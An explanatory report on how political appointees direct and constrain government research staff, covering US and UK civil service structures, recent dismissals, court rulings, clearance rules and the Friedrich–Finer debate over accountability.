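# Political direction and technical standards for expert research staff in public agencies

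## Who the research staff are and where direction can enter their work

Governments employ economists, statisticians, scientists and engineers whose research informs policy. A central bank needs an inflation forecast before it sets interest rates, a health agency needs to know how fast a virus is spreading, and a transport ministry needs to know whether a lower speed limit would save lives. Most of these researchers are career staff, civil servants hired on merit who stay when governments change. They work under political appointees, whom the elected government chooses and who normally leave with it.

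Political direction is any decision by an appointee that shapes what research staff study, how they study it, what they report or when the agency releases it. Much of it is ordinary management, since voters elect a government partly to decide what public money should pay for, including research. But an appointee who can choose the topic may also be able to suppress or rewrite the findings, and then legislators and the public act on distorted information. Since Congress created the merit system in 1883, Americans have argued about how much control appointees should have over the civil service. The argument now extends to the government bodies that test AI models.

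### Who does research inside government

Central banks employ some of the largest groups of research staff. The Federal Reserve Board, which oversees the US central bank, has more than 500 researchers, over 400 with doctorates in economics. They publish in academic journals and write forecasts for the committee that sets US interest rates. Thirteen US agencies, including the Census Bureau, exist mainly to produce official statistics. All 13 have lost staff since January 2025, and six have lost at least a third of their workforce, according to the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics*. In Britain, the Government Economic Service has more than 3,500 members across the civil service, who give day-to-day policy advice as well as doing research.

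Natural scientists work at agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Much of their work is closer to a service than to a journal article. Eos (2026), the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, describes National Weather Service scientists who made forecasts, tracked flood risks and maintained radar systems. They were among the hundreds of NOAA employees who lost their jobs in February 2025.

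AI testers are the newest group. They run AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The US unit is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). In this report, "the US centre" refers to the unit under all three names. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reproduced the centre's task list at the 2025 renaming, which included voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The UK AI Security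 Institute does similar work for the British government.

All these researchers work on their agency's questions, and the agency decides what goes out under its name, whereas university professors mostly choose their own questions and journals decide whether to publish the answers. Federal Reserve economists, who publish journal articles, come closest to the academic model.

Grant holders and outside advisers are easy to confuse with research staff. Grant holders work at universities or institutes on projects that an agency pays for, so political control reaches them through the money. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *How the return of the spoils system could reshape U.S. federal science*, reports federal guidance under which officials with real discretion over grants should lose their protection against dismissal. She warns that appointees could then steer funding away from research that contradicts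 the administration's positions. Outside advisers sit on committees and have jobs elsewhere, so if the government ignores them or ends their committee, they lose a channel to the agency but keep their careers. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) records that the government terminated four committees in March 2025, including the Census Scientific Advisory Committee.

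### The chain from elected leader to researcher

In the United States the chain starts with the President, who picks the most prominent appointees himself. Agency heads pick others. David Lewis (2024) puts the total at around 4,000 at any time since 1980, and the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* puts it at about 3,700. Roughly 1,340 need the Senate's approval. Another 700 to 800 serve below them as political members of the Senior Executive Service, the government's corps of top managers. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Ready to Serve* describes these members as links between the top appointees and the rest of the workforce, and says appointees may hold at most about 10 percent of senior executive posts. Another 1,200 to 1,500, called Schedule C appointees, serve lower down.

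Lewis finds that scientific and technical agencies tend to have fewer appointees than others, because presidents worry about visible mistakes. He also finds that presidents add appointees to agencies whose outlook differs from their own or whose work is central to their agenda. The Environmental Protection Agency is both technical and politically contested, so presidents have reasons both to limit and to add appointees there.

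The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, counted 2,571 Schedule C and political senior executive appointees at the end of the first year of President Trump's second term, compared with 1,793 at the same point under President Biden. In a separate analysis, it found that the number of career members of the Senior Executive Service had fallen by nearly 30 percent since the end of 2024. Researchers therefore probably have fewer career managers between them and the nearest political appointee.

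In Britain, ministers, who are politicians, head the departments, and the permanent civil service works for them directly. The nearest equivalent to an American appointee is a special adviser, a temporary civil servant who gives a minister political advice. The Cabinet Office's *2026 Annual Report on Special Advisers* (2026) counted 159 of them on 31 March 2026, a record according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. That is about one for every 3,300 of Britain's some 523,000 civil servants, compared with about one appointee for every 520 federal employees in the United States. The jobs also differ, since American appointees often run the offices where researchers work.

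British law explicitly separates political advisers from permanent civil servants. Part 1 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, *The civil service*, requires a code under which civil servants must serve the government of the day "whatever its political complexion" and act with objectivity and impartiality. The code need not require objectivity or impartiality of special advisers. A ministerial statement in Hansard's *Special Advisers* (2025) justifies this separation on the grounds that permanent staff can stay neutral if political advice comes from identifiably political people.

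Career status does not always bring job security, and the difference has been important in Washington since June 2026. President Trump's executive order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (White House, 2026) moved a set of "policy-influencing" career posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. The government's personnel office (OPM) maintains in *Schedule Policy/Career* that these posts are not political appointments and that agencies still fill them on merit. But under the rule behind the order, the people in them work at will and cannot appeal a dismissal (OPM, 2026).

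About 8,000 employees moved to Schedule Policy/Career, 97 percent of them in posts at or above GS-15, the top grade of the standard federal pay scale. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, the law professor Nick Bednar (2026) found that the 229-page list consists mostly of managers but includes epidemiologists, health scientists and physicians at the CDC. The list also includes a senior agricultural economist at the Agriculture Department, but only policy advisers at NIST. Bednar cautions that a job title on the list does not mean that everyone with that title moved. Several lawsuits against the policy are pending.

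### Five stages of research

Direction can enter research at five points: the question, the method, the finding, the release and the use. Suppose, for example, that a transport ministry is thinking of cutting the speed limit on rural roads from 60 to 50 miles per hour. Its research staff lower the limit on 40 stretches of road, leave 40 similar stretches alone, and count injury crashes on both for three years. An appointee runs the roads division and answers to the minister.

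Few people would object if, at the start, the appointee asks for a study of speed limits rather than roundabouts and sets a budget. The ministry cannot study everything, and choosing among public problems is a large part of what governments are for. People do object if she frames the question so that it allows only one kind of answer. She can fairly ask how much time drivers would lose under a lower limit, but if she also forbids the staff to count crashes, the ministry will learn about the lost time and nothing about any crashes the limit would prevent. Cancelling the subject is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot tell a sincere change of priorities from a wish not to know.

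Direction can next enter the choice of method. The appointee may insist that the trial include lorry routes because hauliers have complained, or may refuse to pay for the 80 pairs of roads that the staff wanted. A smaller trial gives a less precise answer, and the staff can say so in their report. But if she tells them after two years of data to drop the nine stretches where crashes fell most, she breaks a technical standard, which is a rule of method or evidence that a field's practitioners apply whatever the result. She wants those stretches removed because of their crash counts, whereas her request for lorry routes didn't depend on the results.

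The trial ends, and the draft finding is that crashes fell by 18 percent relative to the unchanged roads. The appointee reads it and asks whether a new motorway, which opened in the second year, might have drawn traffic away from the trial roads. The staff check, find that the motorway accounts for three percentage points of the fall, and change 18 to 15. A political official's question has improved a scientific result, which is a reason not to ban appointees from reading drafts. If she had instead told the staff to write "no clear effect", or had edited the summary herself, she would have been altering the finding, which means changing what it says without evidence. Hardly anyone defends that, and it is difficult for a reader outside the ministry to detect.

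Most agencies require staff to obtain approval, called clearance, before they publish or speak about their research. Holding the speed-limit study for two weeks so that the minister can prepare a response is routine, and so is removing details that would identify crash victims. Shelving the study until parliament has voted on a speed-limit bill is withholding. Nobody has lied and the 15 percent finding is unaltered, but the legislators vote without it. Delay and secrecy are both matters of degree, and governments often justify secrecy on security grounds. White House officials told the US centre in June 2026 to stop issuing public reports on AI models while its internal testing went on, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

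The last stage is the use of the findings. The minister accepts that the lower limit cuts crashes by 15 percent but keeps the 60 limit because she thinks rural drivers' time matters more. Plenty of people would disagree with her, but most would accept that the choice is hers, since crash data can't settle how to weigh driving time against injuries. Staff have to accept her decision. According to the Institute for Government, the British civil service code defines objectivity as rigorous analysis of the evidence and also treats obstructing a policy as a breach. But the minister may not tell parliament that the study found no benefit.

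Appointees can legitimately exert the most influence when choosing the question and deciding what to do with the answer, and the least over the finding itself. Honest people disagree most about how far appointees should influence the method and the release of results, because budgets, deadlines and security affect both but can also be used as pretexts.

Lewis notes that appointees expect to serve two or three years at most. The speed-limit trial alone takes three years, so the appointee who asked for it may have left before the results arrive, and their successor may belong to a party that never wanted the question studied.

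### Three kinds of independence

Defenders of government researchers usually say they should be independent, but the word covers several arrangements. The Commerce Secretary renamed the US centre in June 2025 and his department issued its new task list, yet PBS News calls the centre "an independent division of the Commerce Department".

Independence of the person depends on tenure, meaning whether anyone can dismiss or demote a researcher because of what she found. Independence of the body depends on its place in law, including who created it, who can remove its head and who controls its budget. Congress established the Federal Reserve by statute and gave its governors fixed terms. The US centre grew out of an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, which is a much weaker legal basis. Independence of the product depends on who controls what the agency releases and how it is worded.

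An expert can have any of these without the others. A career scientist with full civil service protection may be nearly impossible to fire, but her agency can still leave her paper in clearance for a year. An economist on a short contract at a central bank works for an institution with strong legal protection but has little herself, because the bank can let her contract lapse. Suppose the transport ministry had given its speed-limit study to a consultant whose contract let her publish whatever she found. She would have no tenure and no institution behind her, and the ministry might never hire her again, but the 15 percent figure would still be published.

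The order removed job protections from the CDC epidemiologists on the June 2026 list but did not change the agency's legal status or its rules for releasing papers. The loss is still likely to affect their papers, because a scientist who fears dismissal may soften a conclusion before any appointee sees it. Tenure therefore gives the papers some protection too.

The most important kind of independence depends on whom it is meant to protect. Tenure protects the researcher and legal status protects the institution, but a legislator about to vote on a speed limit mainly needs the research findings to be independent. Rules can guarantee the release of sound findings and still let political appointees choose the topics, set the budgets and manage the staff.

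Such a guarantee must specify who may decide what at each stage and which publication standards, such as peer review or disclosure of methods and data, research must meet before release. The standards matter because any appointee can object to a study on technical grounds. Suppose the head of the roads division blocks the speed-limit study because she says the comparison roads were a poor match. If she is right, the staff have more work to do, but if the match was good and she dislikes the result, she is withholding it. Telling which is the case requires a standard for a good enough match, preferably one the ministry set before anyone saw the crash figures.

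## How political appointees control research staff

Appointees can shape research without giving orders about a particular study. They choose who runs an agency, decide how easily its staff can lose their jobs, move research offices, set budgets and require approval before anyone publishes. Most of these powers are lawful and serve ordinary management purposes, and administrations of both parties have used them.

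### Choosing and dismissing the head of an agency

The head of a research agency approves its spending plans, choice of projects and release schedule, so appointing that person gives the President some influence over every stage of research. Unless Congress has protected the position by law, the President can also dismiss the agency head at any time without giving a reason.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, publishes the monthly US figures on jobs, unemployment and prices. Its commissioner serves a four-year term and is the only political appointee among roughly 2,000 staff, according to Smith in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency*. But the law that sets the term includes the words "unless sooner removed", so the commissioner has no protection from removal before the term ends.

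On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added just over 70,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, within hours. CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* reported his claim that she had "faked the Jobs Numbers" and found no evidence for it. Economists across the political spectrum and former commissioners also disputed the claim.

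Revisions are a routine part of the bureau's jobs estimates. Each month the bureau asks about 120,000 businesses and public bodies how many people they have on the payroll. Many answer late, so it publishes a first estimate from the answers it has and revises it in each of the next two months, when it also recalculates the adjustment for seasonal hiring. If the late respondents have hired less than the prompt ones, the estimate falls. In this case the figure for May fell from 144,000 new jobs to 19,000, and the figure for June from 147,000 to 14,000. Those changes were large by historical standards, and an appointee could reasonably have asked why the first estimates were so far off. But career staff do the calculations, and commissioners normally see the estimates only after the staff have finished them.

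The bureau also checks its count against employers' tax records once a year. Gurley and Ackerman's *Trump taps career staffer to lead statistics agency whose chief he fired* gives 818,000 as the revision that led to the dismissal, but that number comes from the yearly check announced in August 2024, under Biden. Large downward revisions embarrassed the Biden administration too.

Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni to lead the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Antoni was chief economist of the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, and Trump withdrew the nomination in September 2025 after some Republicans objected. William Wiatrowski, the long-serving deputy commissioner, ran the bureau for a year. In August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had worked at the bureau since 2015 (Mutikani 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto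 wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change to data or methods. William Beach, who ran the bureau in Trump's first term, said he was "relieved" by the choice.

The figures show no sign of pressure. Since the dismissal, the bureau has reported job losses in several months and a jump in inflation, and hours before Matsumoto's confirmation it published the largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing. Pressure is more likely to do damage by making the commissioner cautious. A commissioner can't easily change an estimate that career staff compile, but can postpone a release or end a series, and readers would struggle to tell whether the reason was technical or fear of dismissal.

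Appointees can also remove the outside advisers who check an agency's methods. The Trump administration disbanded boards that advised the BLS and the Commerce Department on economic data. In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), dismissed every member of the agency's two main scientific advisory panels, saying decisions under his predecessor had damaged their integrity.

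### Dismissing officials whom the law protects

McEntarfer had no legal protection against removal, so her dismissal did not test any law. Congress has protected members of many boards and commissions by allowing the President to remove them only for cause, which usually means inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices ended that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it.

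Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one President, that officials who use that power do so on his behalf, and that he cannot answer to voters for subordinates he cannot dismiss. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts counted all three as executive power. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the ruling would disrupt agencies Congress had created to decide on the basis of nonpartisan expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

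Roberts declined to define the outer limits of executive power. He contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which Congress may need for its own work. So a body that only gathers and publishes facts might keep a head protected from at-will removal, particularly if Congress set it up outside the executive departments. But Roberts did not decide that question, and his remark is of little help to the BLS, which is part of the Labor Department.

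He also set the Federal Reserve apart because of its history. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to keep in place an injunction that stops the President from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continues. Roberts wrote that lifting it would reduce protection to "little more than at-will employment" (quoted in Ballotpedia). Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow because it depended on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case. Whether Trump may remove her depends on the facts. For now, the Federal Reserve's economists work for leaders whom a president cannot dismiss at will, unlike researchers in almost any other agency.

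*Slaughter* may also weaken career staff's protection against dismissal. They usually appeal dismissals to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members, like the FTC's, have been protected from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of such bodies at will. A scientist who believes that an appointee fired her over a finding would then have to appeal to board members whom the same President can dismiss.

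The administration has gone further in some cases and argued that Article II of the Constitution, which defines the President's powers, lets him dismiss career staff regardless of civil service law. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told the Inquirer that parts of the *Slaughter* opinion are "exceptionally broad" and could give the President direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Congressional Research Service considers the opinion's effect on civil service tenure an open question, because that tenure rests largely on 19th-century decisions that the Court did not discuss in detail.

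Lower courts have so far resisted the government's Article II argument. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman in New York said that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Merit Systems Protection Board's decisions, had already agreed to hear a similar case as a full court, which it rarely does (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In early December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's challenge proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Immigration judges are Justice Department employees, not researchers, but the government could use the same argument against any career scientist.

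### Weakening job protection

Before firing most career employees, an agency must give written notice with reasons, let the employee reply, and issue a written decision, which the employee can usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The Schedule Policy/Career rule, which took effect on 9 March 2026, removes those steps for the employees whom the President moved into that schedule in June.

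According to a Congressional Research Service history in FEDweek, Trump created a category similar to the rule's, Schedule F, in October 2020, and Biden revoked it two days after taking office. Trump revived it on his first day back. Posts qualify if they have a confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character, a test loose enough for people to disagree about which research jobs meet it. An epidemiologist who writes vaccine guidance arguably influences policy. An economist who compiles a price index supplies numbers that policymakers use, but Erica Groshen, who ran the BLS from 2013 to 2017, told Mutikani that this does not make the job policy-influencing. She fears that the administration will ignore the distinction.

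Agencies proposed the posts, OPM reviewed the proposals, and the President made the final choice. Officials had estimated that the change could affect 50,000 people. An unnamed official later said the President wanted to focus on the most senior policy staff and had no plans to add more job titles, according to FedAgent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. A later order could still add them. The first order left little time to object. In *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, OPM director Kupor (2026) told agencies to date every transfer 3 June, the day Trump signed the order, and gave them seven days to notify staff. Some employees therefore lost their appeal rights before they knew it.

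They also lost an outside route for complaints. Federal law forbids managers to punish staff for their party affiliation, for refusing to take part in political activity or for whistleblowing. Most employees can report a violation to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency. Under the new rule, their complaints stay inside their own agency, where the general counsel or an equivalent official decides them. National Law Review's *The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026) points out that this official may be a presidential appointee who reports to the agency head.

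OPM presents the rule as a way to fix poor performance management and make government more responsive to voters. The rule also requires agencies to write policies against the forbidden practices, and OPM says in published answers reproduced by FEDweek that nobody expects these employees to support the President personally. Whether or not that assurance is sincere, employees can no longer ask an outside body to enforce it.

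The main lawsuit began in February 2025, before the rule existed, when the Government Accountability Project, which defends whistleblowers, and an association of federal employees and retirees sued in Washington, D.C., according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. They expanded the case in June 2026 to cover the final rule and the President's order. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress granted these protections and the President cannot cancel them by moving people to a new category. The court does not appear to have decided the challenge to the rule by early December 2026, so the rule remains in force.

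Schedule Policy/Career does not act on any one stage of research. It raises the price of refusing an appointee at all of them.

### Moving a research office

An agency head can usually rearrange offices without new legislation, and a research office's place in the agency determines how many managers there are between its scientists and an appointee. In July 2025 the EPA announced the end of its Office of Research and Development, which had studied pollution and estimated the toxicity of chemicals for the whole agency. Graham (2026), in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*, reports that a new unit inside the Administrator's office has replaced it. The EPA said the new unit, the Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, would put science at the forefront of its rule-making.

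The old office, which Graham calls "formerly independent", was independent only in a limited sense. A presidential appointee headed it and reported to the Administrator. But the office had its own managers and budget and was separate from the divisions that write pollution rules, so its scientists could study a chemical before anyone had proposed to regulate it. In the new structure, the Administrator's staff are close enough to influence which chemical the scientists study first.

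By June 2026 an EPA official had acknowledged that the administration's priorities sway the agency's research. This is not improper in itself, because appointees' claim to decide is strongest when the agency is choosing what to study. It would be much more serious if those priorities influenced how the unit estimates a chemical's toxicity, which does not depend on who is in office, but the reported remark does not establish that. The reorganisation also brought heavy job losses. The EPA had worked to dismiss more than 1,000 scientists from its research arm, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* (2026).

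Trump's first administration had already shown that moving an office can weaken a research staff without anyone having to order changes to its papers. In 2019 the Agriculture Department moved its Economic Research Service, which studies farming, food prices and rural poverty, from Washington to the Kansas City area. The department argued that the move would save money and bring the economists closer to farmers. Critics suspected that it wanted to be rid of economists whose findings had annoyed it. Most of the staff who were told to relocate left instead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, later found that the agency's output fell and then largely recovered, but its workforce was much less experienced.

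### Setting the agenda, the budget and the number of staff

Congress decides how much money an agency receives and can attach conditions to it. Within those limits, appointees choose projects, fill vacancies and decide which data to stop collecting. These decisions mostly affect which questions staff study, but a smaller budget also weakens their methods because they can only afford smaller samples.

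Climate research shows how far the agenda can swing between administrations. Biden told agencies in his first weeks to treat climate change as a government-wide priority. The second Trump administration barred federal scientists from a meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, and cancelled the next National Climate Assessment, according to Eos. An administration may prefer other subjects, and Trump had promised voters this change. But a 1990 law requires a national assessment at least every four years, so cancelling one is harder to defend than declining to fund a new study. The American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society responded with a special collection of research papers, which continues the scientific work but lacks the government's authority.

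Congress sometimes uses the same power directly. In 1996 it cut $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, the amount the agency had spent on gun injury research, and barred the agency from using injury-prevention money to promote gun control. The law did not forbid gun research, but the CDC largely stopped funding it for more than 20 years.

Funding problems have damaged the BLS's data more visibly than the dismissal of its commissioner. Mutikani reports years of inadequate funding under both Democratic and Republican administrations. In 2025 the bureau reduced the sample of prices behind the Consumer Price Index and ended about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown then stopped it from collecting the household survey, so it published no unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap in its history. More than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026.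 This kind of damage can happen without anyone wanting a particular result, but a less precise price index is easier for a displeased politician to attack.

The second Trump administration has also cut federal staff. Eos counted 2,313,216 federal employees in September 2024 and 2,084,618 in January 2026, a fall of nearly 10 percent. NASA lost 4,890 people, including more than 2,000 senior staff, and closed the office of its chief scientist.

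The courts have limited how the administration may make such cuts but have not questioned its power to shrink agencies. In September 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that OPM had acted unlawfully in directing agencies to dismiss thousands of recent hires, because Congress gave each agency the power to dismiss its own staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). He did not order the agencies to reinstate the workers. The Supreme Court had allowed other mass dismissals to proceed that July.

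A more selective round of cuts came during the shutdown, when the administration told agencies to lay off people whose programmes did not fit the President's agenda. About 4,200 employees at seven agencies, including the EPA and the Commerce Department, received notices, according to *'Working People Won'* in Common Dreams, a left-leaning outlet. A judge blocked the layoffs and the employees got their jobs back. In a settlement in September 2026, the administration agreed to withdraw the policy. If the layoffs had gone ahead, appointees could have ended a line of research by dismissing everyone who worked on it, without having to say what was wrong with the work.

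Hiring can have the same effect more slowly. From 2025 OPM required agencies to ask applicants for career jobs to write an essay on how they would advance Trump's policies and executive orders. Lawyers for the unions that challenged the question said it appeared in more than 70,000 job postings. OPM said the question was optional and that political beliefs could not decide who got a job. Judge George O'Toole blocked it in September 2026, finding no legitimate reason to ask applicants for civil service jobs about their politics, according to Raymond in *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants*. Nobody has shown how many scientists the question kept out, and it is probably impossible to find out how many saw it and did not apply.

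### Approving papers, talks and press contact

Appointees can most directly stop or change a finding during clearance. Agencies often have good reasons to require clearance, because reviewers catch errors, protect confidential data and prevent a staff member's opinion from passing as government policy. The law also gives agencies wide latitude. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties.

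Much depends on who approves publications. Career scientists and editors traditionally reviewed the CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, which publishes the agency's findings on outbreaks and causes of death. In 2020, appointees in the health department's communications office pressed to review and change its COVID-19 articles. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, the acting health secretary temporarily barred the department's agencies from issuing any public document or communication without approval by "a Presidential appointee". New administrations often pause announcements while their appointees settle in, and this pause lasted only until the start of February. But the weekly report missed two issues, its first interruption in more than 60 years.

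The EPA's 2012 scientific integrity policy forbids all employees, including the agency's leaders, from "suppressing, altering, or otherwise impeding the timely release of scientific findings or conclusions". In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the EPA replaced it with a version that restated the agency's procedures and created the post of Chief Scientist. An order from Trump in May told agencies to return to the policies in force at the end of his first term, and it put senior appointees in charge of enforcing them; the EPA reposted the 2012 text on 21 August 2025, according to *Trump Signed Executive Order* (2025), from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP).

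The EPA still forbids withholding or altering scientific findings, in the same words as in 2012. But it has lost the additional procedures, along with some confidence that the people who enforce the ban would use it against an appointee.

A ban also failed to prevent the best-known recent case. In September 2019 Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the National Weather Service office in Birmingham told the public that the state would see no impact. Five days later NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, issued an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham forecasters. In 2020 an investigation found that Neil Jacobs, then NOAA's acting head, had violated the agency's scientific integrity policy. Trump has since chosen him to lead the agency again. The appointees had used NOAA's name to contradict an accurate finding that the forecasters had already published.

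Some officials in earlier administrations altered research reports in the strict sense. Philip Cooney, a senior environmental official in George W. Bush's White House and a former oil industry lobbyist, edited drafts of government climate reports that agency scientists had already approved. His changes made the evidence for warming look less certain. He resigned in 2005, days after the press published the edited pages.

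Rules on public speaking tend to survive a change of party. Immigration judges sued in 2020 over a policy that restricted their speeches. The policy began in Trump's first term and continued under Biden, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court sides with Trump in dispute over immigration judges’ speech restrictions* (2026). The Supreme Court sided with the administration on procedural grounds, overturning a ruling that had let the judges' case go ahead in an ordinary federal court. The administration had argued that such disputes belong in the complaint system that the Merit Systems Protection Board oversees. A scientist whose agency refuses to clear a conference talk would not get a ruling from the board until after the conference.

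### How often scientists report interference

Documented cases show that interference happens but not how common it is, so the usual way to find out is to survey staff. In 2018 the EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, surveyed the whole agency and received 4,320 responses, a rate of 23.5 percent. Among respondents who felt able to judge, 59 percent (1,425 people) were dissatisfied with the agency's culture of scientific integrity, and 57 percent with how it released scientific information to the public. However, 56 percent were satisfied with how the EPA carried out its 2012 scientific integrity policy.

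The percentages look less dramatic as shares of everyone surveyed. A response rate of 23.5 percent implies that the inspector general surveyed about 18,400 people, so the 1,425 dissatisfied respondents were about 8 percent of those surveyed. The true share among all staff could be anywhere between that and well over half, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. People with a grievance may be more likely to reply, but people who fear for their jobs may be less likely to.

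The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has surveyed federal scientists under several presidents. In its 2015 survey of four agencies, under President Obama, between 46 and 73 percent of respondents, depending on the agency, thought their agency gave too much weight to political interests, so the complaint is not confined to Republican administrations. In 2018 the group wrote to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies, and about 4,200 replied, or roughly 7 percent. Even if half the respondents had reported interference, that would show it for only about 3 percent of the scientists contacted.

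Another problem with asking scientists about "political interests" or "inappropriate influence" is that they may mean different things by these terms. One may mean that an appointee rewrote her conclusion, and another that the minister or agency head read his report and chose a different policy, which is the government's right. Self-reports can also miss real interference. A scientist whose paper has waited eight months for clearance may never learn whether an appointee blocked it or a busy manager forgot it, and one who dropped a topic to avoid trouble may not count that as interference.

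Clearance records would be firmer evidence of political control than opinions. An agency could record how many papers staff submitted, how long each one waited, how many it refused or changed, and whether an appointee made each decision. It would also need to record the reason for each refusal, since a low approval rate could equally result from weak papers.

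## The argument for political direction and how far it reaches

Whether an appointee has interfered with research or merely managed it depends on what her office entitles her to decide. When she cancels a climate study or holds back a draft, her critics and defenders often agree about what happened. They disagree about whether an election gave her the authority to do it. The argument that it did has four steps:

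1. Public power must answer to voters.
2. Research staff influence how the government uses that power.
3. Political appointees are the link between research staff and voters.
4. Therefore, appointees should direct research staff.

Most people accept this reasoning for soldiers and tax inspectors. How well it applies to researchers depends largely on which stages of research "direct" covers, because the premises support control over some stages much better than others.

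### Kratsios's defence of appointee oversight

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, argued for political direction in the journal *Science* in June 2025, when he defended Executive Order 14303, under which appointees enforce research standards inside agencies. He wrote that "those appointed to represent the people" have a responsibility to "help direct and coordinate" publicly funded research in the national interest. Taylor (2025) reports in *Ruse or Reform?* that Kratsios wanted to keep "partisan politics" out of science but also to protect democratic government from "the excessive influence of the scientific establishment".

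Worry about a scientific establishment is much older than this administration. *The Role of the Expert in Government*, an essay from the mid-20th century, mocks social planners who would turn experts into a "new priesthood". The worry has decent grounds, since experts have their own preferences. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) note that people who choose to work in an environmental agency are unlikely to be a random cross-section of the population. They also cite research that found senior career officials in the late Reagan years were much more liberal and Democratic than the Congress of 2007.

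Experts also make mistakes, sometimes across whole fields. In 2015 a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published experiments and got a statistically significant result in only about 36 percent of them. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, worried that the administration would misuse the order, but also described journals that were slow to retract papers and fields that united against credible criticism. The White House's *It is Possible to Support Science and Hold It Accountable* (2025) quoted him approvingly and accused some scientists of putting "partisanship before professionalism".

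These are good reasons for someone outside a research team to check its work, but weaker reasons for that person to be a political appointee, who also has preferences and usually stronger ones about the policy at stake. Days after his editorial, Thorp criticised the administration for citing fake studies in a CDC report on vaccines. Opposing biases do not cancel out unless somebody re-examines the evidence, and an appointee who does that is no longer relying on her election mandate.

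### Friedrich, Finer and neutral competence

Two political scientists debated how to hold officials accountable during the Second World War. Carl Friedrich argued in *Public policy and the nature of administrative responsibility* (1940) that legislators could no longer supervise officials closely because government had become too technical. He thought the public also had to rely on officials' professional standards, since other specialists could tell when an official had ignored established knowledge in the field, even if a minister could not.

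Herman Finer replied in 1941 that elected representatives should direct officials in as much detail as was technically feasible, and that officials should not choose their own course. He thought a civil service that answered mainly to its own conscience would end up ruling the country. He also argued that responsibility to the public makes government more efficient in the long run, so he did not think democratic control made administration worse.

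Jackson (2009), in *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate*, reduces the debate to a distinction between accountability, which means obeying orders, and responsibility, which means acting on one's own judgement of the greater good. For officials who grant licences or set pollution limits, Finer's case for accountability is stronger, because voters have little control over an official who may disobey whenever she thinks the public would be better off.

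The debate applies less neatly to research staff. Finer wanted elected people to control what officials do. A minister can order staff to count road crashes, and he can raise the speed limit whatever they find, but his orders can't change how many crashes there were. Friedrich's professional check also works better on researchers than on most officials, because outside specialists can rerun an analysis if they can see the data and methods. But they will miss an error that the whole profession shares, and this is the part of Finer's case that still applies.

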